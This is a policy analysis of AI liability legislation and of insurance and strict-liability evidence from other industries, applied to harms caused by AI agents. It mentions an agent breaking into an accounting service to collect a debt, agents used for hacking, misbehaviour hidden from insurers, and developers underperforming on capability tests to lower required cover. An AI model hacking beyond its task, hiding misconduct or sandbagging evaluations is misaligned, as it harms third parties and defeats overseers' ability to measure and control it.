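The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) tried to cover modified models as well as originals. A company created a new covered model if it fine-tuned (further trained) an existing one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that used less computing and cost no more than $1 million created a "derivative", which the bill also covered. Fine-tuning that cost $5 million, enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ operations at $2 per chip-hour, fell into neither category. A company could have left the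 bill's main categories by spending more on fine-tuning, though another clause, on copies combined with other software, might still have covered many agents. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* lists the Senate version as dead in June 2025.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), or H8052, covers AI systems of any size and no longer excludes injuries to users. It also improves the test for when the role of a user or intermediary relieves the developer of liability. The developer avoids liability if one of them negligently caused the system's conduct, but not merely because one of them could have anticipated it.

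The 2026 bill's defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines. If the defences apply, they now protect the developer from every kind of liability, including claims under existing law. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, but its agent behaves as well as a competent human would have. The victim could then lose a negligence claim that might have succeeded under existing law, even though the bill is meant to make suing easier.

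The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H8052 because a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use it. This objection is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but weaker for an agent that the developer hosts.

### Defects, reasonable care and the EU's withdrawn directive

Other bills cover a wide range of software and use a test of fault or defect to decide which cases lead to liability. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, defines AI so broadly that a spreadsheet for forecasting sales may qualify. Victims could sue a developer for carelessness, or hold it strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. To prove a design defect, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an agent, that alternative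 might be a design that requires approval before the agent uses someone else's computer. A court would then still examine supervision, but only for the product and accident in that case.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the deployer can also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This gives deployers a reason to choose solvent suppliers, but it helps victims only if the deployer can pay. PolicyRisk lists two more senators who joined as cosponsors in March 2026, and it lists no votes on the bill.

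The Vermont General Assembly's *liability standards for developers and deployers of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), or H.792, requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. It covers generative AI and "high-impact" systems, which include those that control critical infrastructure or play a decisive part in hiring. A system can be high-impact "regardless of the number of parameters and supervision structure", so human supervision does not exempt it. A developer that tests its system, reduces foreseeable risks and publishes the required information gets a presumption that the system was not defective.

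Vermont's bill contains a more basic drafting error. To prove a defective design, a plaintiff must show that the developer "accounted for" both intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones. The drafters presumably meant the opposite, because accounting for those uses would usually help the developer's defence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, whether or not they were careless. A court judging whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after sale, but the directive sets no threshold of autonomy. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or that it caused the harm is excessively difficult, the court can presume what is too difficult to prove. Manufacturers can generally avoid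 liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help developers of poorly understood models.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover property they use solely for professional purposes or data they use for any professional purpose. The fitness studio would get nothing for its booking records or lost income. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

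In 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help some of the remaining victims. The directive dropped the Parliament's strict liability and compulsory insurance. It would have left each country's fault rules in place but made fault easier to connect to harm. If the deployer had skipped a test that would have prevented four in ten break-ins, a court could have presumed that skipping it led to the break-in, and the deployer would have had to rebut this. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

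In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Governments and companies had questioned whether the EU needed a third set of rules after the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. The Commission was also cutting regulation to make European companies more competitive, and it made the announcement in the same week that the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European technology rules at a summit in Paris. It is hard to know how much the American pressure mattered, since the proposal had already made little progress. Voss, who was by then in charge of this proposal too, opposed the withdrawal. Businesses harmed by someone else's agent still have to rely on national laws, some of which make fault harder to prove than others.

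### The return of "agent", and the end of an excuse

The US incidents of 2026 led members of Congress to write bills specifically about agents. Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer facing such a claim would have reason to argue that its product was a chatbot and that the user was the one who acted.

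The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc. Hacking is easier to recognise than agency, but the "reasonable limits" test reintroduces a negligence standard and could be difficult to apply to a model that companies use to find flaws in their own software.

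The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The word "unintended" also needs a definition, because the developer, the deployer and the user may each have intended something different.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* calls the Air Canada chatbot case a touchstone for lawmakers considering who should pay. California's AB 316, which the nonprofit LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI, only stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming harm on the system's autonomy. It creates no strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, which is often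 nearly the same as arguing that the agent acted on its own.

The ARCH Act goes further by barring the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The Future of Life Institute (2026) includes a similar bar in a companion product liability bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer. That bill also lists human control among the factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a model is defective. A victim could therefore cite an agent's independence as evidence that the model was defective, while the company could not use it as a defence.

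| Bill or law | Who is covered | Which systems | Which harms | Fault standard | Insurance | Test of autonomy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York A8833 | Developers | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m | Injuries to non-users | Strict, if a human's conduct would be wrongful | None | None; compares the model with a human | In committee, January 2026 |
| Vermont H.792 | Developers, some deployers | Generative or high-impact AI | Physical, financial, reputational, emotional | Reasonable care | None | None; supervision is irrelevant to "high-impact" | Introduced 2026 |
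| Rhode Island H8052 | Developers, including fine-tuners | Any AI system | Injuries, except from defamation | Strict, if a human's conduct would be wrongful | None | None; compares the system with a human | Sent to committee, February 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, some deployers | Almost any predictive or decision-making software | Physical, financial, reputational, emotional | Negligence, or strict for defects | None | None | Introduced September 2025 |
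| CLAIM Act | Developers | Developers' agents | Harm to third parties | Strict | None reported | "Agent" | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | AI agents | Hacking | Reasonable limits, for developers | None reported | "Agent" | Introduced autumn 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Frontier AI | Unintended actions against third parties | Liability for the model's actions | None reported | Whether the action was unintended | Discussion draft |
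| California AB 316 | Developers, modifiers, users | Any AI system | Any harm in a civil suit | Unchanged | None | Bars the autonomy defence | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some sellers | Products, including software | Death, injury, private property and data | Strict for defects | None | None; learning ability is relevant to defect | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

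The insurance column is the most surprising, because scholars often pair strict liability with compulsory insurance. A legislature that leaves insurance out doesn't have to estimate how much harm each kind of system could do, but it also leaves small companies unable to pay the damages they owe.

### A $50 million loss under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer worth $400 million trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, its largest training run so far, and lets anyone download it. A ten-person company with $2 million in assets turns the model into an agent that collects unpaid invoices. To recover one debt, the agent breaks into an accounting service and corrupts the records of several thousand small firms. Nobody is hurt, but the firms lose a total of $50 million, with $10 million in repairs and $40 million in lost income.

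Under the ARCH Act, the firms get nothing. The developer has never passed the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and the property damage is far below $1 billion. Even if a court decided that the accounting service was critical infrastructure, the computing threshold would still exclude the developer. The firms would also get nothing under New York's bill, because it too depends on computing power.

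Rhode Island's 2026 bill would cover the developer despite the model's size, since a person who broke into the service would have committed an offence. If the company that built the agent was careful, the developer could owe up to $50 million, provided that "injuries" includes lost income. If the company's carelessness caused the break-in, the developer would owe nothing under the bill. The firms could still sue the company, but it has only $2 million. Unless they had another claim against the developer, they might then recover only 4% of their losses, whereas they might recover all of them if the company had been careful.

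The AI LEAD Act covers both the model and the financial losses. The firms would have to show that the developer was careless or that the model was defective, perhaps because a reasonable alternative way of training it would have made break-ins much rarer. The developer might reply that the other company had changed the product substantially, but that argument would be difficult to make if the developer had advertised the model for building agents. The Act defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but its enforcement clause gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Several thousand incorporated firms could therefore lose even if the court found the model defective.

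The firms could not recover compensation under the EU directive, because they are not individuals. A self-employed bookkeeper whose records the agent corrupted could not recover either, because the records were for professional use.

Under the European Parliament's 2020 plan, there would have been an insurer to pay the firms if the list of high-risk systems had included such an agent. The plan's cap would have limited their combined compensation to €1 million, about 2% of their losses.

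## Measured effects of strict liability and compulsory insurance in other industries

For decades, American states have made certain industries strictly liable for accidents or required them to carry insurance, and economists have measured the effects. The strongest studies concern oil wells and petrol stations, where small companies seem to have become much safer once they had to buy private insurance. There is much less evidence that strict liability prevents more harm than negligence rules do, and some drivers and coal miners may have become less careful when someone else paid for accidents.

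### Making small companies find an insurer

Oil and gas companies in Texas must plug their wells when production ends, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). A small operator could pump a well dry and then go bankrupt, leaving an "orphan" well for the state to plug. Some operators already had to post security, usually a bond, and in 2001 the legislature extended this requirement to all of them. The bond company has to pay if an operator doesn't plug its wells, so the company has a reason to check the operator before issuing the bond. Bond premiums depend on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

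Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. The deadlines ran from March 2002 to February 2003, and operators with early and late deadlines were otherwise much alike. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies still waiting for their deadline. It found that small companies produced less and that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

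The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that operators were about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely than usual to leave the industry that year. Among the smallest fifth, whose revenue was below about $27,000 a year, 28% left, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in both years.

Orphan wells per lease fell by 65%, violations of water-protection rules by about 25%, and blowouts (uncontrolled eruptions of oil or gas) per active drilling rig by 69%. These figures are less reliable than the ones for output because they compare all of Texas before and after the change. For violations and blowouts, the "after" period also begins when the law passed, nine months before the first bonds were due. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison group, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. The result for orphan wells barely changed, but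 that comparison is imprecise because few Louisiana operators left the industry in those years.

The Texas bonds were small. An operator with up to ten wells posts $25,000, as McFarland explains in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, while plugging ten wells would cost at least $200,000 at typical prices. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that required bonds were too low to plug an average orphan well in 11 of 13 states. The Texas rule therefore can't have worked only by making operators pay for the damage they might do. It probably worked largely by requiring each operator to find a company willing to issue it a bond, which the worst operators would have found difficult or expensive. If so, requiring insurance might remove some of the least careful companies that deploy AI agents, even if the coverage were far smaller than the possible harm, though it would presumably remove some harmless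 companies too.

Underground fuel tanks are a better test of how much pricing matters. Federal rules issued in 1988 require owners to have at least $1 million of coverage per leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same fee per tank, typically about $100 a year. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there needed private insurance.

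Private insurers priced coverage for each tank by its age, material, construction and leak history. In 2004, one insurer's rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years.

| Leaks a year per 100 sites | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
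|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal law required better tanks by the end of 1998, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Their figure assumes that leaks would have fallen by the same absolute amount in Michigan as in Illinois without the change to private insurance. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. Private insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks, still a large effect.

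Owners' responses make the result more convincing. Stations that stayed open in Michigan removed about one tank in six, while those in Illinois and Indiana kept about as many as before. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost roughly $2,700 in interest and similar expenses. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. The rest came from closures, because the two states lost about the same share of their stations, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed in Illinois.

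The study has weaknesses, since only one state changed its system and more than half of the Illinois tanks had no recorded installation date. It also compares two kinds of compulsory cover, so it can't show what would have happened without any. Owners with private insurance had more reason to hide a leak, because reporting one raised their premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that many hid leaks, because concealment risked a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner closed or replaced a tank. An AI agent that misbehaves leaves no polluted soil to test, so concealment would be a bigger problem for its insurer.

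Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines and safety orders, two alternatives to insurance, don't work well with small tank owners, who can escape fines through bankruptcy and tend to ignore the orders. An AI agent deployer with $15,000 in the bank would be in much the same position.

### Moving the danger to a company that can't pay

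The Texas results seem less impressive over a longer period. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) studied the effects of well sales using records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tended to go to companies with little revenue. Five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that had not been sold, and the results were worst when the buyer was a small firm.

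Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small company with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But that doesn't explain why buyers were slower to plug wells that had already stopped producing. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant, which took over several hundred old wells drilled by larger companies. It arrived in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

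Bonds also offer less protection when many companies fail together. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year during the pandemic, and that a wave of abandoned wells followed. In the podcast episode *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans with Sarah Armitage*, Armitage recommends adequate financial security from the start of a well's life, when the owner is more likely to have money. The equivalent for AI would be to require the developer to have cover when it releases a model, instead of waiting for a small deployer to build an agent on it.

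A company can also subcontract its dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Regulators found Kepone dust covering the plant's floor and illegal discharges into the James River. They fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was then worth $32 and never paid. Alberini and Austin (1999) describe this case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* to introduce their study of whether many companies did the same.

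Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied substances that make workers ill many years after exposure. That delay gives a company plenty of time to spin off the hazardous work before claims arrive. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. But an increase in small companies doesn't prove that anyone was evading liability, because higher liability also changes costs and prices throughout an industry, which can attract new companies that are able to pay claims.

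More recent evidence comes from the effects of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection with those where it changed little. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% in the better-protected group, apparently because these subsidiaries invested less in controlling pollution. This is good evidence that corporate structure affects how much care companies take, and a developer could put a risky agent in a subsidiary far more easily than a chemical company can move a factory.

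### Strict liability compared with negligence

In the studies of wells, tanks and subsidiaries, the law changed who would pay or how much, but not whether victims had to prove carelessness. Alberini and Austin studied the effect of that requirement by comparing injuries from chemical spills across states from 1987 to 1995. After Congress made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the most contaminated sites, states passed their own laws for other sites. The number of states applying strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the rest relied on negligence.

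In their simplest comparison, strict liability appeared harmful. States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states that relied on negligence, and they still had about 40% more after allowing for permanent differences between states. Alberini and Austin, in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, had likewise found that states that adopted strict liability had higher spill rates both before and after adopting it.

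One explanation is that states with many spills choose stricter laws. To account for this, Alberini and Austin estimated how likely each state was to adopt strict liability, using its past spills, waste sites, residents' education and other characteristics, and used that estimate in place of the law itself. The result reversed, and strict liability now seemed to cut injuries roughly in half, though a separate calculation suggested a slower improvement of about 10% over five years.

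This result is hard to rely on. The method works only if the characteristics that predict a state's law don't affect its later injuries in other ways. Past spills probably don't meet this condition, because a state with many old chemical plants will tend to have spills next year under any law. Alberini and Austin also had no data on which companies had insurance, and they could not calculate the fully corrected margins of error that their method required.

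Their findings on company size may be more useful. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small factories was associated with about 1.2% more injuries, while the number of larger factories made no clear difference. Under negligence, injuries instead rose with the number of larger factories. This fits the idea that large companies had passed dangerous work to small ones. But in the published version of the study, Alberini and Austin (2002) add that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, because existing small firms may have specialised in riskier processes. Their main conclusion is still that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of spills.

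Workers' compensation is the closest thing in American law to strict liability combined with compulsory insurance. Employers pay fixed benefits for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and most must carry insurance. In return, injured workers generally can't sue their employer. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared workplace deaths in states with higher and lower benefits and estimated, in work published in 1989 and 1990, that deaths would be roughly a fifth to a third higher without the system. Deaths are a good measure because employers can hardly hide them and workers can't exaggerate them. But every state they studied had workers' compensation, so they had to extrapolate beyond their data to estimate deaths without it. States with generous benefits may also have been stricter about safety in other ways.

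Historical studies compare the two rules more directly, because most states replaced negligence lawsuits with workers' compensation in the 1910s. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. The change shifted some of the cost of accidents from workers to employers. Factories could become safer because their owners could put guards on the machines. Mines could become more dangerous because miners earned more by working faster, and they worked in separate underground rooms, often out of the foreman's sight.

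### Insurance and liability that weaken care

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in the 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They found that deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers. They also found about 6% more deaths in states that adopted no-fault laws, under which injured drivers claim on their own insurance and have less right to sue.

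The first estimate seems too large. Suppose 1% of drivers buy insurance because of a new law, and that they had previously caused 1% of deaths. For total deaths to rise by 2%, these drivers would have to become three times as dangerous. Even if they had already been twice as dangerous as the average driver, their risk would have to double. People who drive without insurance also tend to have few assets, so they had little to lose in a lawsuit even before they were insured. The no-fault result is also disputed, because David Loughran's 2001 study for RAND, a research organisation, found no significant effect of these laws on accidents. Cohen and Dehejia are probably right that insurance makes some drivers less careful, but their estimates of the size of the effect are unreliable.

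Liability can also make the people it protects less careful. The General Aviation Revitalization Act, a 1994 federal law, generally ended lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of that age. Accidents became less likely after the manufacturer's liability ended, and pilots and owners seemed to take more care. This is persuasive evidence about pilots, but it is weak evidence about manufacturers, who had designed and built those aircraft long before their liability ended.

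For AI agents, the aviation result matters most when the person instructing the agent is also the one harmed. If a developer must compensate a user whose files an agent deletes, the user has less reason to keep a backup. The result matters less for the fitness studio's owner, who never chose to use the agent, though even the owner might delay fixing a security flaw if they expected full compensation.

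The different results for tanks and cars fit Shavell's conclusion about what insurers can observe. An insurer can easily check whether a tank has double walls, and the tank stays in the ground for decades. A driver's attention changes from minute to minute, and insurers between 1970 and 1998 had no way to observe it. The starting points also differed. Michigan's tank owners already had full cover at a flat price, so private insurance gave them a new reason to be careful. A previously uninsured driver with savings already had a reason to be careful, and insurance removed part of it.

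Supervision of an AI agent has some features of both. Insurers can check a rule that an engineer must approve each change as easily as they can check the walls of a tank, but whether the engineer reads the change first is harder to check, like a driver's attention. Logs might help, for example by showing that someone approved 400 changes in ten minutes, but insurers would have to know which patterns to look for.

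### Do punitive damages deter companies?

In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* (1998), Viscusi compared the few states that don't allow punitive damages with the others. If punitive damages deterred companies, the states without them should have had more toxic pollution and accidents. He found no sign that they did, and concluded that punitive damages had no safety benefit to offset their costs.

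Theodore Eisenberg replied in the same law journal that the comparison was a poor test of deterrence. This seems right, because courts seldom award punitive damages against companies, so any effect on a state's total accidents would be small and easy to miss. A company that sells the same product everywhere also has little reason to make it less safe for the states without punitive damages. Viscusi's result is therefore evidence against a large effect of punitive damages as courts now award them, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

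It is even weaker evidence about near-miss damages, because the juries in his study set awards without a formula. No court has applied Hanson's formula or Weil's, so nobody has data on how companies would respond.

### What officials had to identify

Most of these laws used a simple coverage trigger. In several cases, a clerk with a registry could tell whom the law covered.

| Setting | What brings someone under the rule | Where disputes arise | Nearest equivalent for AI agents |
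|---|---|---|---|
| Texas wells | Operating a well; the bond depends on the number of wells | Who must plug a well after a sale | Number of agents running, which can change within minutes |
| Fuel tanks | Owning an underground tank that isn't exempt | Whether the owner or the operator of a franchised station is liable | A registered model, though a downloaded copy has no site to inspect |
| Toxic spills | Releasing a hazardous substance | Which company released it | A listed event, such as breaking into a computer |
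| Workplace injuries | Employing someone | Whether the work caused the injury, and who counts as an employee | Deploying an agent for customers |
| Cars | Registering a vehicle | Few, apart from uninsured drivers | An identity number for each agent |
| Small aircraft | The aircraft's age, size and use | Newly replaced parts, which get their own 18-year limit | A model's release date and the computing used to train it |

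The simple triggers worked partly because the law didn't have to sort the covered objects by risk. Federal rules required cover for a tank whether it was new fibreglass or rusting steel, and insurers in Michigan then charged very different prices. Tanks are also easy to tell from other objects, so the exact wording of the statute mattered little. A law that required cover for every AI agent could also leave insurers to sort by risk, but it would still have to distinguish agents from chatbots and ordinary software. A law covering all three wouldn't have to make that distinction, but it would require policies for a great many harmless programs.

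Texas's bond requirement is too crude because it rises with the number of wells but ignores most of what makes a well expensive to plug. Ho recommends that bonds vary with a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater, all of which an official can measure. Nobody yet has a similar list for AI agents. The number of agents would be a particularly poor measure, because a company could replace a hundred short-lived agents with one that does the same work.

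### Small deployers, large developers and rare disasters

Compulsory cover in Texas mainly affected small companies. Large drillers left at the usual rate, and their violations hardly changed. The same would probably be true of AI agents that cause ordinary accidents. An insurance requirement could change the behaviour of a two-person company with a booking assistant, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which ran most of the agents in the 2026 incidents, can already pay for losses from such accidents. Strict liability might still influence them, but the studies comparing it with negligence are the weakest.

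Removing small companies was good for Texas because production moved to companies with better records. A new AI deployer has no record. If insurers refused to cover any newcomers, the insurance requirement would favour established companies whether or not they were safer.

Michigan's insurers also had far more experience than insurers of AI agents would have. The state had more than 1,500 leaks a year in the early 1990s, and the same kinds of tank had been in use for decades. An insurer of AI agents would have a short list of public incidents, mostly from tests of models that their developers soon replace. Leaks at different stations are largely independent, but a fault in one model exists in every copy, so an insurer covering a thousand deployers of that model could face a thousand claims in the same week.

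The effect of insurance on the worst risks may be impossible to measure by comparing accident rates. To test whether compulsory insurance reduces leaks by a fifth, from 6.5% to 5.2% of sites a year, economists would need about 5,100 sites in each group for one year. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. For an AI accident with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 per deployer, they would need about 3.5 million deployers in each group to detect the same proportional reduction. After a catastrophe that destroyed the insurers and the courts as well, economists could not collect another year of data for comparison.

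The measured losses were also small enough to insure. The average leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, well within the $1 million of required cover. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to accidents like the one at the fitness studio, and perhaps to the $50 million loss at the accounting service, if insurers offered policies that large. Nuclear power, which has its own liability law, poses risks closer to those that worry Weil, but it has had too few serious accidents to measure whether that law made reactors safer.

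## Whether insurers can and will set the limits on AI agents

Private insurers seem to have made Michigan's petrol stations safer because they could inspect fuel tanks and base premiums on their condition. Supporters of compulsory insurance for AI hope that insurers will do the same for agents, so that legislators don't have to decide which agents are too dangerous to sell.

Suppose the law bars the two-person company from deploying its booking assistant without $1 million of cover. The company applies to an insurer, whose underwriter decides whether to offer a policy and at what price. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say the underwriter should ask whether the system recommends actions or carries them out, how much people oversee it, how open-ended its task is, and whether it works with other agents. Several of the report's writers work for insurers,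 and Cristian Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells this kind of cover.

Their pricing formula starts with the expected loss. If the assistant runs 100,000 errands a year and one in 500,000 ends in a break-in that costs $40,000, the expected loss is $8,000. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, for the sector it works in, and for the chance that many customers will claim at once. If the last adjustment adds 50% and the insurer wants a 20% profit margin, the premium is $15,000. If users must approve anything unusual, and the insurer thinks this halves the risk, the premium falls to $7,500.

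The insurer needs a test of what counts as approval, and a mistake could double the premium. That may determine whether a small company can sell its assistant. If the assistant earns $10,000 a year before insurance, the company can sell it only at the lower premium.

Legislators must also say what the policy has to cover. Otherwise an insurer could sell a cheap policy that excludes break-ins, and the company would comply with the law while its most likely victims stayed unprotected.

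### Cover that grows with dangerous capabilities

Weil wants required insurance cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would base the amount of cover on the largest harm the system could plausibly do, while the insurer would base the premium on the harm it expects. The regulator would therefore need a way to measure how dangerous a system is, but not a definition of an agent. This helps because Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) concede in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that a fully satisfactory definition of AI agency is hard to find.

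American nuclear law already uses such a scale. A research reactor licensed for up to 10 kilowatts of heat needs $1 million of cover, and one licensed for between 1 and 10 megawatts needs $2.5 million. For larger reactors below commercial size, a formula sets the amount by multiplying power by a factor for the nearby population. A commercial reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity needs $500 million.

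AI has no standard measure of capability, comparable to a reactor's power in kilowatts, that a regulator could use to set the required insurance cover. A regulator could test how well a model breaks into computers, but the score depends on which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets. A developer that wants to buy less cover also has a reason not to bring out the model's full ability in the test. Customers can connect a model to new tools the day after the test, whereas a reactor's licence limits its power.

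The harm an AI agent could cause depends on its job as well as its model. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both may use the same model and safeguards, but the trading agent could lose far more. A scale based only on the model's capabilities would require the same insurance cover for both.

Another of their suggestions, the "rule of two", is easier to check. It lets an agent do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An inspector can determine most of this from the agent's permissions. But the booking assistant fails because it reads strangers' websites, knows its user's payment details and makes bookings. Most useful agents would probably fail too.

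The sliding scale is also limited by how much cover insurers will sell. The LessWrong reply to Hanson suggested requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of cover for the most ambitious laboratories. The largest specialist AI policies pay up to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. A $10 billion requirement would currently stop any laboratory that couldn't show it had the money itself. Above the largest available policy, the sliding scale becomes a ban on companies without large reserves. Where that ban begins depends on how much capital insurers are willing to risk, which has little to do with how dangerous the next model is.

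### Reactors and self-driving cars

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring AI catastrophes. Each commercial reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which would add around $15 billion. This gives owners a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Liability is capped at the sum of these two amounts, and Congress has promised only to consider what further help is needed.

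Defining who must be insured under the Price-Anderson Act is simple, because every reactor has a licence and a known address. It is harder to define the accidents after which victims no longer have to prove fault. The Act lifts that requirement only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires a substantial release of radiation beyond the site and substantial damage. The damage can qualify if, for example, at least five people off the site die or are hospitalised with radiation injuries within 30 days. The Commission decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 didn't meet the definition, though insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

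Britain took a different approach to self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which a minister kept a list of vehicles able to drive themselves safely in at least some situations. If a listed and insured vehicle caused an accident while driving itself, its insurer had to pay the victim, who didn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer could then dispute fault with the manufacturer and try to recover the money.

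The list let a victim's lawyer check whether the rule could apply. But the lawyer would also have had to show that the car was "driving itself", which the Act defined as a mode in which nobody controls the car or needs to monitor it. An agent whose user ticked "approve all" would raise the same question. Officials could also be slow to list vehicles, and had listed none by 2024, when Parliament replaced the list with an authorisation scheme. A regulator could probably keep a list of twenty frontier models, but not of every agent that customers build on them.

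### Trout's nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear rules to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. This liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, and it would be capped well above what the developer could pay by itself. Compulsory insurance would make the money available.

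The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them do less. Exclusive liability reduces the number of lawsuits and lets insurers commit more money to one policy, because they don't also have to insure every supplier and customer against the same accident.

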